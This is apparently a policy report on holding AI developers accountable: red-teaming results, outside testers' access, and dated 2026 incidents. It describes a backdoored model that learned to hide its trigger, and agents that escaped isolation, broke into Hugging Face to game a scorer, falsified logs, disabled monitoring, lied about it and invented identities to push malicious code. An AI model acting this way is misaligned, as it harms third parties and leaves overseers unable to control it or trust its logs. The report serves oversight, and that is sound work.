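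All these results also depend on who the attackers were. The automated attacker that Anthropic ran in 2026 did better than the best human participants on nearly every comparison. Earlier tests in which people failed are still accurate records of what people could do, but they are now less useful because they didn't include the strongest attacker a safeguard has to face.

### Adversarial training and new attacks

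Adversarial training reliably makes a model more resistant to the attacks it was trained on and to close variations on them. Whether this resistance extends to other kinds of attack is much less certain.

The evidence is mostly discouraging. HarmBench, a public set of red-teaming tests from 2024, included a model trained against one automated attack. The model resisted that attack very well but was far more vulnerable to attacks in which a second model rewrote the request in plain language. HarmBench suggested training on several kinds of attack at once, which is sensible but can't include kinds that nobody has invented yet.

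*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues more broadly against trusting a defence that has been tested only against old attacks. The researchers designed new attacks for each of twelve published defences, several of them based on training. Against most of the defences, the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority. The original tests were not necessarily dishonest, but they left out attackers who adapt to the defence, as real attackers do.

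Training on failures can also hide a problem. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately built a backdoor into a model, then tried to remove the bad behaviour with adversarial training. The model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well on the red team's prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The backdoor was artificial, and a model without one might respond differently to the training. But when a model has had this kind of training, passing the same red-team prompts is only weak evidence that the cause of the bad behaviour is gone.

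Adversarial training is still worth doing, because many attackers copy published methods, and a model that resists those methods is harder for them to misuse. A promise to do it is worth about as much as a promise to fix known bugs. To support a stronger claim, a developer would have to leave whole families of attacks out of training, test the model on them, and let people who know how the defence works try to break it.

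### What a system card would have to state

The statement "Our red team found no universal jailbreak" could describe a month of expert work or an afternoon spent trying a list of old prompts. The table lists what a system card would need to add, with the nearest equivalent from Anthropic's classifier tests.

| The card states | Why it matters | Example from the classifier tests |
|---|---|---|
| The version attacked, and which safeguards were on | A result for a prototype may not hold for the product | People attacked a prototype; automated tests covered the improved version |
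| Who attacked, and what they knew about the defence | Experts who can adapt find more than volunteers repeating old attacks | 183 active participants, chosen partly for experience |
| Hours and number of attempts | Zero successes means little without them | About 4,720 hours, between 3,242 and 7,417 |
| The targets, and the rule for counting a success | A stricter rule gives a lower rate | In the later tests, half the score of an unguarded model |
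| Successes, with a confidence limit | A small test can miss a high failure rate | None of 183 people, so probably below 1.6% of similar people |
| The same measure without the safeguards | Shows how much the safeguards contributed | 86% of automated attacks without them, 4.4% with them |
| Harmless requests refused | A model that refuses everything is easy to defend | An extra 0.38%, later 0.05% in total |
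| Results on new kinds of attack after any retraining | Separates general resistance from memorised answers | A public challenge, which produced one universal jailbreak |

The successful prompts are the only part of this that would help an attacker, so a developer has good reason to share them only with outside testers or a regulator. The number of attempts, the hours spent and the counting rule are safe to publish, and a developer that has run a serious test already has them.

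## Tests and reviews by outsiders with special access

Outsiders with special access have prompted one company to redesign its safeguards and have caught mistakes in its account of its own risks. But they work on terms the developers set, and a developer or a government can end the arrangement at short notice. They have examined red-teaming closely and oversight to some extent, but they do not seem to have searched a frontier model's training data for hazards in any published test or review.

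Companies give outsiders special access mainly to test a model before release, attack its safeguards, or review the company's risk report. Occasionally outsiders investigate an incident, as METR did after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Testing a model before release

OpenAI gave nine other organisations access to GPT-5 before releasing it in August 2025, according to evidence the Future of Life Institute compiled later that year. One of them was METR, which used its own tests to check whether GPT-5 could automate AI research, copy itself and operate outside human control, or carry out sabotage.

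OpenAI gave testers early versions of the model as well as the candidates for release. The deepest access it offered was to a version with no filters and no training to refuse requests. No tester had continuous access for more than three weeks. The testers worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI gave it, and METR published a full report, which concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk in any of the three ways, so OpenAI had nothing to fix.

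The timing was less satisfactory, because OpenAI's outside tests finished after the company had put the model into broad internal use. That order is reasonable for catching misuse by customers. It makes much less sense for catching sabotage, because a model prone to sabotaging its developer would already have had the chance.

The figure of nine organisations also overstates the number of independent testers, because it includes the red team of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

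### Attacking the safeguards

Government testers have had much deeper access to Anthropic's safeguards, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). For about a year, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked successive versions of the constitutional classifiers, before and after Anthropic released the models the classifiers protected.

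The two institutes devised their own attacks. Anthropic gave them models with protections ranging from none to full, prototypes of new safeguards, documents on how the safeguards worked, lists of known weaknesses, and the detailed rules on what the classifiers should block. They could also see the score a classifier gave each attempt, so they could tell whether their last change had brought them closer to success. An ordinary attacker learns only whether a request got through. If testers with this much help had failed, that would have been good evidence that the safeguards were strong.

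The institutes found several universal jailbreaks, including one that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single vulnerability. This is probably the clearest published case of outsiders getting a developer to change a safeguard. The institutes also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

However, nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which didn't publish how many hours the institutes spent, how many of their attacks failed, or how long each repair took. It also didn't explain who could edit or block the institutes' reports, so readers can't tell whether they would have heard about a weakness that Anthropic declined to fix.

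### Reviewing the company's own argument

A reviewer of a risk report checks the report's argument. METR piloted this kind of review with Anthropic in October 2025. The next one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), gives an unusually open account of how the two organisations worked together.

In the risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on its own in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR decided which claims to question. It read the full report, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and a draft of an internal Anthropic review. It also got answers to more than two dozen questions. The work took three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March, and began after the model's public release.

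Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review and, because the process was still a pilot, could also veto its publication. METR could say publicly that it was doing the review, so a veto would have been hard to hide. In the end, METR reworded one minor point. METR wants future agreements to drop the veto. That seems right, because a company will be most tempted to veto the reviews that readers most need to see.

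METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. It was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model might recognise when it was being tested. METR also had its own evidence that Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks. It reasoned that if Anthropic's assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour, it might also have missed something worse.

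The review is most useful on a survey of Anthropic's staff. The company reported that none of the 16 participants thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. The five may have misread the question, but METR thought that following up with the people who gave the worrying answer might have put pressure on them.

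Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. The revisions changed the report's argument, not the model or its safeguards. METR also recommended changes in practice, such as monitoring nearly all use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instead of 10%. Readers would probably not have guessed the 10% figure from a general promise to monitor models internally.

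METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in another Anthropic risk report. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still accepted the conclusion because of tests and public experience accumulated since the model's release.

In two reviews, METR relied partly on the model having been in public use without a disaster. This is a sensible way to assess an old model, but it won't help a reviewer who has to judge a new one before release, when only the company's argument and the tests are available.

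Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but did not (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). That is unfortunate, because Anthropic had by then raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

METR has also written a report itself, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which it assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers know whether the redacted material matters without seeing it.

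### Rivals as testers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, through an API and with some safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts.

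A competitor has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, but it may soften its report because the other company is writing one too. The companies did not publish their agreement, so it is unclear whether either could have blocked the other's findings. It is hard to identify anything that changed as a result of the exercise. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had already released, but did not credit the exercise for them. Each company had only black-box access, so neither could learn much about the other's training data or internal monitoring.

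### What deeper access buys

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared auditors with different levels of access to the same model, which had been trained to pursue a hidden goal. During fine-tuning, a "reward model" often scores a model's answers. The researchers gave their model documents describing made-up quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these quirks and to conceal that it was doing so.

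Four teams who did not know the goal had three days to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and its training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed.

The result supports what Casper and colleagues argued about black-box audits, but it comes from only four teams. Even if access made no difference, there would be a one in four chance that the single team to fail was the one with the least access. The three successful teams had both the data and the internals, so the comparison can't show which helped more. The training data also contained documents that described the quirks, and there might be no such documents for a model that developed a bad goal by accident.

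Even so, this is the best direct evidence that testers can miss a model's hidden goals when they have only the access companies usually give outsiders. The team that failed had roughly that access, so the result matters to every claim that a model has no hidden goals.

### How the terms compare

The Future of Life Institute's evidence from late 2025 covers eight companies but includes nothing on outside testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The table gives the testing terms at the other five.

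| Company and model | Named testers | Deepest access | Longest continuous access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute, Apollo Research | Early versions, through an API | Not given | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR and both government institutes | No filters, no training to refuse | 2 to 3 weeks | OpenAI approves work done before release; testers are free to publish on the released model |
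| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | Company staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | None | No filters, no training to refuse | More than 5 weeks | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A research academy under a Chinese ministry | No filters, no training to refuse | Not given | Testers are free to publish after release |

According to its own survey responses, xAI gave its testers the longest access of the five. But it did not name them, so nobody can ask them what they did or found. Z.ai's terms also look liberal, although its tester answers to a ministry and may have its own reasons not to publish.

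Google DeepMind's outside testers chose their own methods, but the company's staff rated how severe the findings were and wrote them up. This limits the testers' independence, because an alarming finding could appear in the report as a minor issue. DeepMind also pays its testers, which is less of a problem, since somebody has to fund the work.

The table understates the access some testers get. The entry for Anthropic describes work on one model, but by then the government institutes had seen far more of Anthropic's safeguards. The terms in the table are also a year old, and since October 2026 a METR team at Anthropic has had access similar to an employee's.

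### How easily access can end

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1, the version for general use, but looser safeguards.

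Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision about the institute. It came closest in its launch announcement, where it limited Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to widen access. Later that month, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first.

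That probably explains much of what happened, but not all of it. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also restricted the previous model, Mythos 5, to selected US organisations, and the institute still tested it. The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, at about the time it was unable to do the same for Mythos 5.1. The American tests of Astra may have finished sooner, but this is a guess.

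The request seems to have affected more than one launch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out on 22 September. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test them either. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that British officials feared only Washington would review frontier models.

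The administration then withdrew its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times on 12 October and based on a Telegraph report. American companies may now share models with the institute before release, but they are not required to.

METR tested Mythos 5.1, and its results supported Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was low, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The UK, however, lost the chance to find weaknesses in time for Anthropic to fix them before launch. This did not break a promise in Anthropic's safety policy, under which outsiders run evaluations only "as appropriate". A year of close cooperation had created an expectation of access but had not committed Anthropic to providing it.

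### When the test is the hazard

Deep access often means switching off a model's protections, so a careless tester can cause the kind of harm the test is meant to prevent. According to Ticong, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs in cyber tests that the UK institute reported in August 2026. Seventeen of those actions involved Mythos 5. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

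The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the cyber safeguards. Anthropic blamed both weak security controls and the model's behaviour. The episode revealed something important about Mythos 5, but it also led Anthropic to pause some outside cyber tests.

Commercial testers have had similar trouble. ITPro traced incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" at Irregular, a security testing firm. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, was one of the nine organisations that tested GPT-5. When several developers hire the same few specialists, one firm's mistake can affect all of them. Developers that promise outside testing should therefore say who secures the test environment and who watches the model during the test.

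### What outsiders have not examined

Most outside work concerns red-teaming. Testers have tried to get past filters and refusals, and have measured what a model can do without either. METR has reviewed oversight, questioning how much of Anthropic's own use of its models is monitored and whether the company's alignment tests would catch a model that was hiding something. It recommended red-teaming the monitoring too, which would be a better check than reading a description of it.

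The gap in outsiders' access is training data. The EU's code of practice lists "relevant training data" among the information companies should give outside evaluators, but none of the company entries in the Future of Life Institute's evidence mentions an evaluator receiving any. Anthropic reports in the system card for Mythos 5.1 that it filtered the model's data using methods including classification. The card gives no error rates for the filtering, and its review of training data is part of Anthropic's own assessment.

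METR came closest in its review of the Opus 4.6 risk report. Anthropic had used a model to scan its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model practises during training, for any that rewarded seeking power. It gave METR the results and disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. Staff had checked those and found that they looked no worse than the rest. METR suggested a better prompt for the scan, recommended using several different models with human checks, and downgraded its objection from significant to minor. However, METR assessed only Anthropic's description of the scan and did not inspect the environments itself.

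Outsiders have also searched a frontier developer's training data in at least one lawsuit. In 2024, during The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, the company set up two virtual machines on which the newspaper's lawyers and experts could search OpenAI's training data. They spent more than 150 hours looking for copied articles. An expert in biological weapons could use the same arrangement to look for dangerous papers, if a developer agreed or a court or regulator required it.

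## The record of incidents, disputes and weakened promises

The events of 2026 exposed few plainly broken promises. More often, the wording was too loose for anyone to prove a breach, or the company kept its promise and harm followed anyway. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause and, as far as outsiders know, had never paused under it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It switched off many of the usual safeguards because they would have hidden what the models could do, and relied on isolation instead. The AI agents were meant to work alone and without the internet. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks.

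Some agents that were stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, but it did not.

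For judging OpenAI's promises, the weeks before the attack matter more than the attack itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it give this sequence:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a run of the same test and worked out that agents were using an internal service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
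- **4–5 July:** The agents' activity crashed the service. The security team found that somebody had taken administrator control of it, shut it down and made repairs. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board.
- **7–8 July:** The tests resumed. Within about a day, agents had built a new message board and were back on the internet.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that it had suffered an attack.
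- **19–21 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to the agents. It connected them to the attack the next day, told Hugging Face, and went public the day after.

OpenAI therefore had three warnings before the attack. It already used other models to monitor its agents' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim is plausible, but OpenAI has expanded the system since July and now knows what to look for. An alert might not have been enough, because on 27 June the staff understood much of what was happening and let the run continue.

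For that reason, the most useful change may be a rule about how people respond to alerts. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule has a trigger, a required action and a deadline, so an inspector with the alert logs could check whether staff follow it.

California's lawsuit and OpenAI's reports differ on how OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, though in both accounts Hugging Face noticed the attack first. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's reports, the company found out through its own alert. Fortune (2026) reported that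 Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it when it announced the break-in, which fits OpenAI's version better.

| What OpenAI had said | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections by default | It did, but agents got out through flaws nobody had known about | Kept and insufficient |
| It monitors models with "a variety of techniques" and applies its framework "in some cases internally" | It monitored reasoning in other internal work but not in these tests | Too vague to break |
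| It will halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards | It did not say in July whether the model was at that level | Too vague to settle |
| Its tests ran under strict control and constant oversight, as California describes its public assurances | Agents misused its systems for weeks | Broken, if the state's description is accurate |

The pledge to halt development caused the most argument. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), several safety advocates argued that the July model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model meets one definition of that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading put the model past the threshold.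 He also thought OpenAI could argue otherwise, because another definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the agents had shown that. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold.

The pledge's wording also weakens it. OpenAI promised to halt until it had "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so on a literal reading it could resume once it had written those safeguards down.

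In practice, OpenAI ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold a month later. These costly steps may have achieved much of what a halt under the policy would have. But OpenAI presented them as a response to the incident, so nobody learned what would have triggered the promised halt.

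### What METR could and could not examine

METR's inquiry is the best outside evidence about the incident. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned on two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They received about 1,300 full transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was far more than three people could read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

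OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, and the inquiry left out the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. METR can therefore confirm a great deal about what the agents did, but readers must rely on OpenAI's account of why staff did not stop the run in June.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its wording. METR stands by its conclusions, and the admission makes the report easier to trust, but an investigator who depends on being invited back still has a reason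 to soften its criticism.

Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, making it look as if they had run different commands. OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers rather than the automatic scorer. The falsification still affects every promise that relies on logs, because a log is weak evidence of what an agent did if the agent can alter it.

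### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. This approach partly avoids the problem of vague policies, because the state can argue that OpenAI's statements misled the public without proving that the company broke a particular sentence of its safety policy. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

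The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's chronology partly supports this, since staff had seen agents reach the internet in May. The decision to test without the usual safeguards is easier to defend, but it made containment the main protection, and OpenAI resumed the tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal service.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California's suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

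The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. The court orders probably matter more, because they could make a voluntary practice, such as monitoring internal tests, mandatory.

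### A dispute over one phrase

Five months before the break-in, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard that its policy required. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke more definitely in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it the first model that "hits" the level.

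Under the Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity requires tighter security, safeguards against misuse by customers, and help for the people who defend computer systems. It also requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. The dispute was about this last requirement.

The Midas Project says in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the High rating should have triggered the misalignment safeguards. It considers the case part of a pattern in which commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. It also accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53.

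Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had clarified its intention in the system card, which states that the extra safeguards apply only when a model combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning that it can work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy.

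The Midas Project has the better argument. OpenAI had published the framework almost ten months before it issued the clarification, which came out with the model it exempted. A company may well notice an ambiguity only when it first applies a rule, and it should then clarify the rule. But if a system card can narrow a policy on launch day, the policy doesn't bind the company much. The framework's loose wording still makes it hard to call this a proven breach.

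OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the model's abilities in opposite ways. It had no proof that the model was dangerous at hacking, but it took the safer approach and applied the safeguards against misuse as a precaution. Yet it treated the lack of proof that the model could work independently for long periods as a reason not to apply the safeguards against misalignment.

The July agents then worked for days without human direction. Johnson told Nolan that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. Even on OpenAI's narrower reading, the safeguards seem to have been required. The phrase "large-scale" is still open to argument. OpenAI says only a few of its staff used the internal model, while METR reports the tests launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. A better policy would specify whether "large-scale" refers to the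 number of people or the number of agents.

### How the promise to pause weakened

Anthropic loosened its promise to pause in stages, and competitors became more important at each one.

| Anthropic's policy | What the company promised | Exception for competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, September 2023 | To pause scaling, or delay releases, whenever its safety measures fell behind its models | Only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly heading for catastrophe |
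| Version 2, October 2024 | To restrict a model, and if necessary stop training stronger ones, until it had the required safeguards | It might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without similar safeguards |
| Version 3, February 2026 | To delay in certain scenarios; in others it "would strongly consider" pausing | One delay depends on clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model |

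Anthropic's main argument for the last change was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to study the most capable models and influence how others handle them. It also cited the ambiguity of its own thresholds and the fact that governments had not adopted the rules it had hoped for. It thought the strongest protections it had envisaged, especially security against the most capable states, were probably more than any single company could achieve.

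These are serious reasons. A promise that a company cannot keep without help is not worth much, and it may tempt staff to decide that a model has not crossed a threshold when it has. A pause by one company might also do little good.

Critics argue that the new condition will rarely be met. Developers feel the most pressure to cut corners when several of them are closely matched, but then none of them can find clear evidence that its rivals are far behind. The company also judges the evidence itself. The blogger thezvi and members of the Future of Life Institute's panel have made related objections.

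Other companies have similar clauses. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions included announcing the change publicly and keeping its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Those conditions make the clause easier to check than a general appeal to competition.

Anthropic did not break its old promise, because it withdrew it openly. It is harder to say whether the new policy fits the Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high. That pledge made no exception based on what competitors do. But companies set their own risk thresholds, so Anthropic can probably satisfy the wording by changing what risk it counts as acceptable.

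The old promise probably helped push Anthropic to prepare stronger safeguards, which it had ready to turn on in May 2025. Anthropic still sometimes pauses without the promise, as its recent pause in general releases shows. But outsiders can no longer point to a rule to argue that a pause is due.

### Other incidents and promises kept

Hugging Face was one of several victims. California cites unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. One of these cases seems to be a breach of an Australian Medicare portal in June. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

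In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two such cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission. One of the agents falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

These cases probably broke no promise, because OpenAI's policy doesn't require a person to approve an agent's risky actions. But they show that even when a developer keeps its promise to monitor agents, the monitoring can fail if the agents can switch it off.

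Kept promises attract less attention, partly because a safeguard that prevents harm leaves no incident to report. The clearest examples are cases where a company could not rule out a danger and added protections anyway. Anthropic did this in 2025 over the risk of biological weapons, and OpenAI did it with GPT-5.3-Codex, though one of the safeguards in that case is disputed. OpenAI could have used the lack of definitive evidence as an excuse to give the model a lower risk rating.

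Such safeguards can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found during the attack. Its staff first tried to defend the company with a model from a leading American lab, but the model's restrictions on cybersecurity, which were evidently working, got in their way. They switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Fortune.

### Why the record is lopsided

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and much of it is public because OpenAI published it, so the record is a poor basis for ranking companies. Suppose one company has 20 incidents in a year, notices 16 and publishes 12, while another has 100, notices 20 and publishes 2. Judged by published incidents, the first would look six times worse, although it had a fifth as many incidents and noticed a much larger share of them. An expert quoted by Scientific American thought some companies may have been less forthcoming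 than OpenAI and Hugging Face.

OpenAI's record is incomplete too. According to Xinhua, the company told Californian investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished cases are minor or overlap with the published ones, and the state complains that OpenAI refused to give it details of all the incidents it knew about.

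Lawsuits could make companies less willing to publish. California uses both OpenAI's October report about disabled monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise against the company. A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings, or not to look for them. But the state also objects to what OpenAI left out, so withholding information is legally risky too.

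Companies could make their reports easier to compare by publishing how many agent runs they monitored and how they searched for incidents. Forty incidents found in a careful search of nearly all activity would be more reassuring than four found by accident. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of serious misbehaviour. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

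## Technical proof of what a model was trained and tested on

A developer can already prove, without publishing the data or the weights, that it finalized a dataset by a certain date or that a particular model got a certain score on a test. Proving that a large model was trained only on the declared data is much harder, and nobody has yet shown how to do it at frontier scale.

### Committing to a dataset

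A cryptographic hash turns any file into a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A developer that publishes a dataset's hash reveals nothing useful about the data, but can't swap the data later without someone noticing.

To let an inspector check samples, the developer and the inspector could proceed as follows:

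1. The developer hashes each document together with a secret random number. Without that number, outsiders could hash a document they suspected was in the dataset and look for a match.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, called the root, remains.
3. It publishes the root before training starts.
4. The inspector then picks documents at random.
5. The developer reveals those documents, their secret numbers, and the neighbouring hashes that connect each one to the root. For a billion documents, that is about 30 hashes per document.
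6. The inspector recomputes the root. If it matches, the documents were in the committed dataset.

This takes little computation because the developer only has to read and hash the data once, whatever the model's size. It works only if the hash function is sound and the developer can't predict which documents the inspector will pick.

A commitment protects a record from later changes, but the record may have been false from the start. Hashing the transcripts that OpenAI's agents had falsified, for example, would only have preserved the false versions. A developer could also commit to a clean dataset and train on a different one.

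### What a random sample can catch

Suppose a developer divides its data into shards (large batches of documents) and promises to run every shard through its filter. An inspector picks n shards at random and runs the same filter on them again. If a fraction p of all the shards skipped the filter, the chance of picking at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the shards skipped the filter, an inspector who checks 300 has about a 95% chance of finding one. If only 0.1% did, the chance falls to about 26%, and the inspector would need to check about 3,000 to get back to 95%. An unfiltered shard should be easy to recognise, since it would probably still contain many documents above the filter's cut-off.

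Single documents are much harder to find. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. If a set of a billion documents contains 250 harmful ones, an inspector who reads a million at random has only about a 22% chance of finding at least one. To reach 95%, the inspector would have to read about 12 million, which at a minute each is roughly a hundred years of full-time work. The inspector would also have to recognise the document as harmful.

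Sampling can check that a company followed a process if a serious breach would leave traces in many places, but it can't show that something rare is absent. An inspector could instead run a classifier over every committed document, but it would detect only the kinds of document it was built to recognise.

### Re-running parts of the training

A developer that has committed to a dataset must still show that the model was trained on it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced "proof of training data", meaning any procedure that lets a developer convince a checker which data produced a given set of weights. The checker could repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as every AI developer combined, so Choi and colleagues looked for cheaper checks.

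In this scheme, the developer gives the checker a transcript containing the training data, the code, the settings, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals). The developer must also derive its random choices from the data by hashing all the documents, combining the hashes with a random number, and using the result to set the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would change the whole order. This makes it very hard to invent a false dataset afterwards that would produce the same weights.

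The checker can then test whether a checkpoint predicts the data declared for that stage better than comparable text the model was never trained on. Models show this advantage right after training on a batch of text, and it gradually fades. If the advantage is missing, the developer probably skipped the data or made up the checkpoint. Testing 1% of the data was enough to detect even small omissions.

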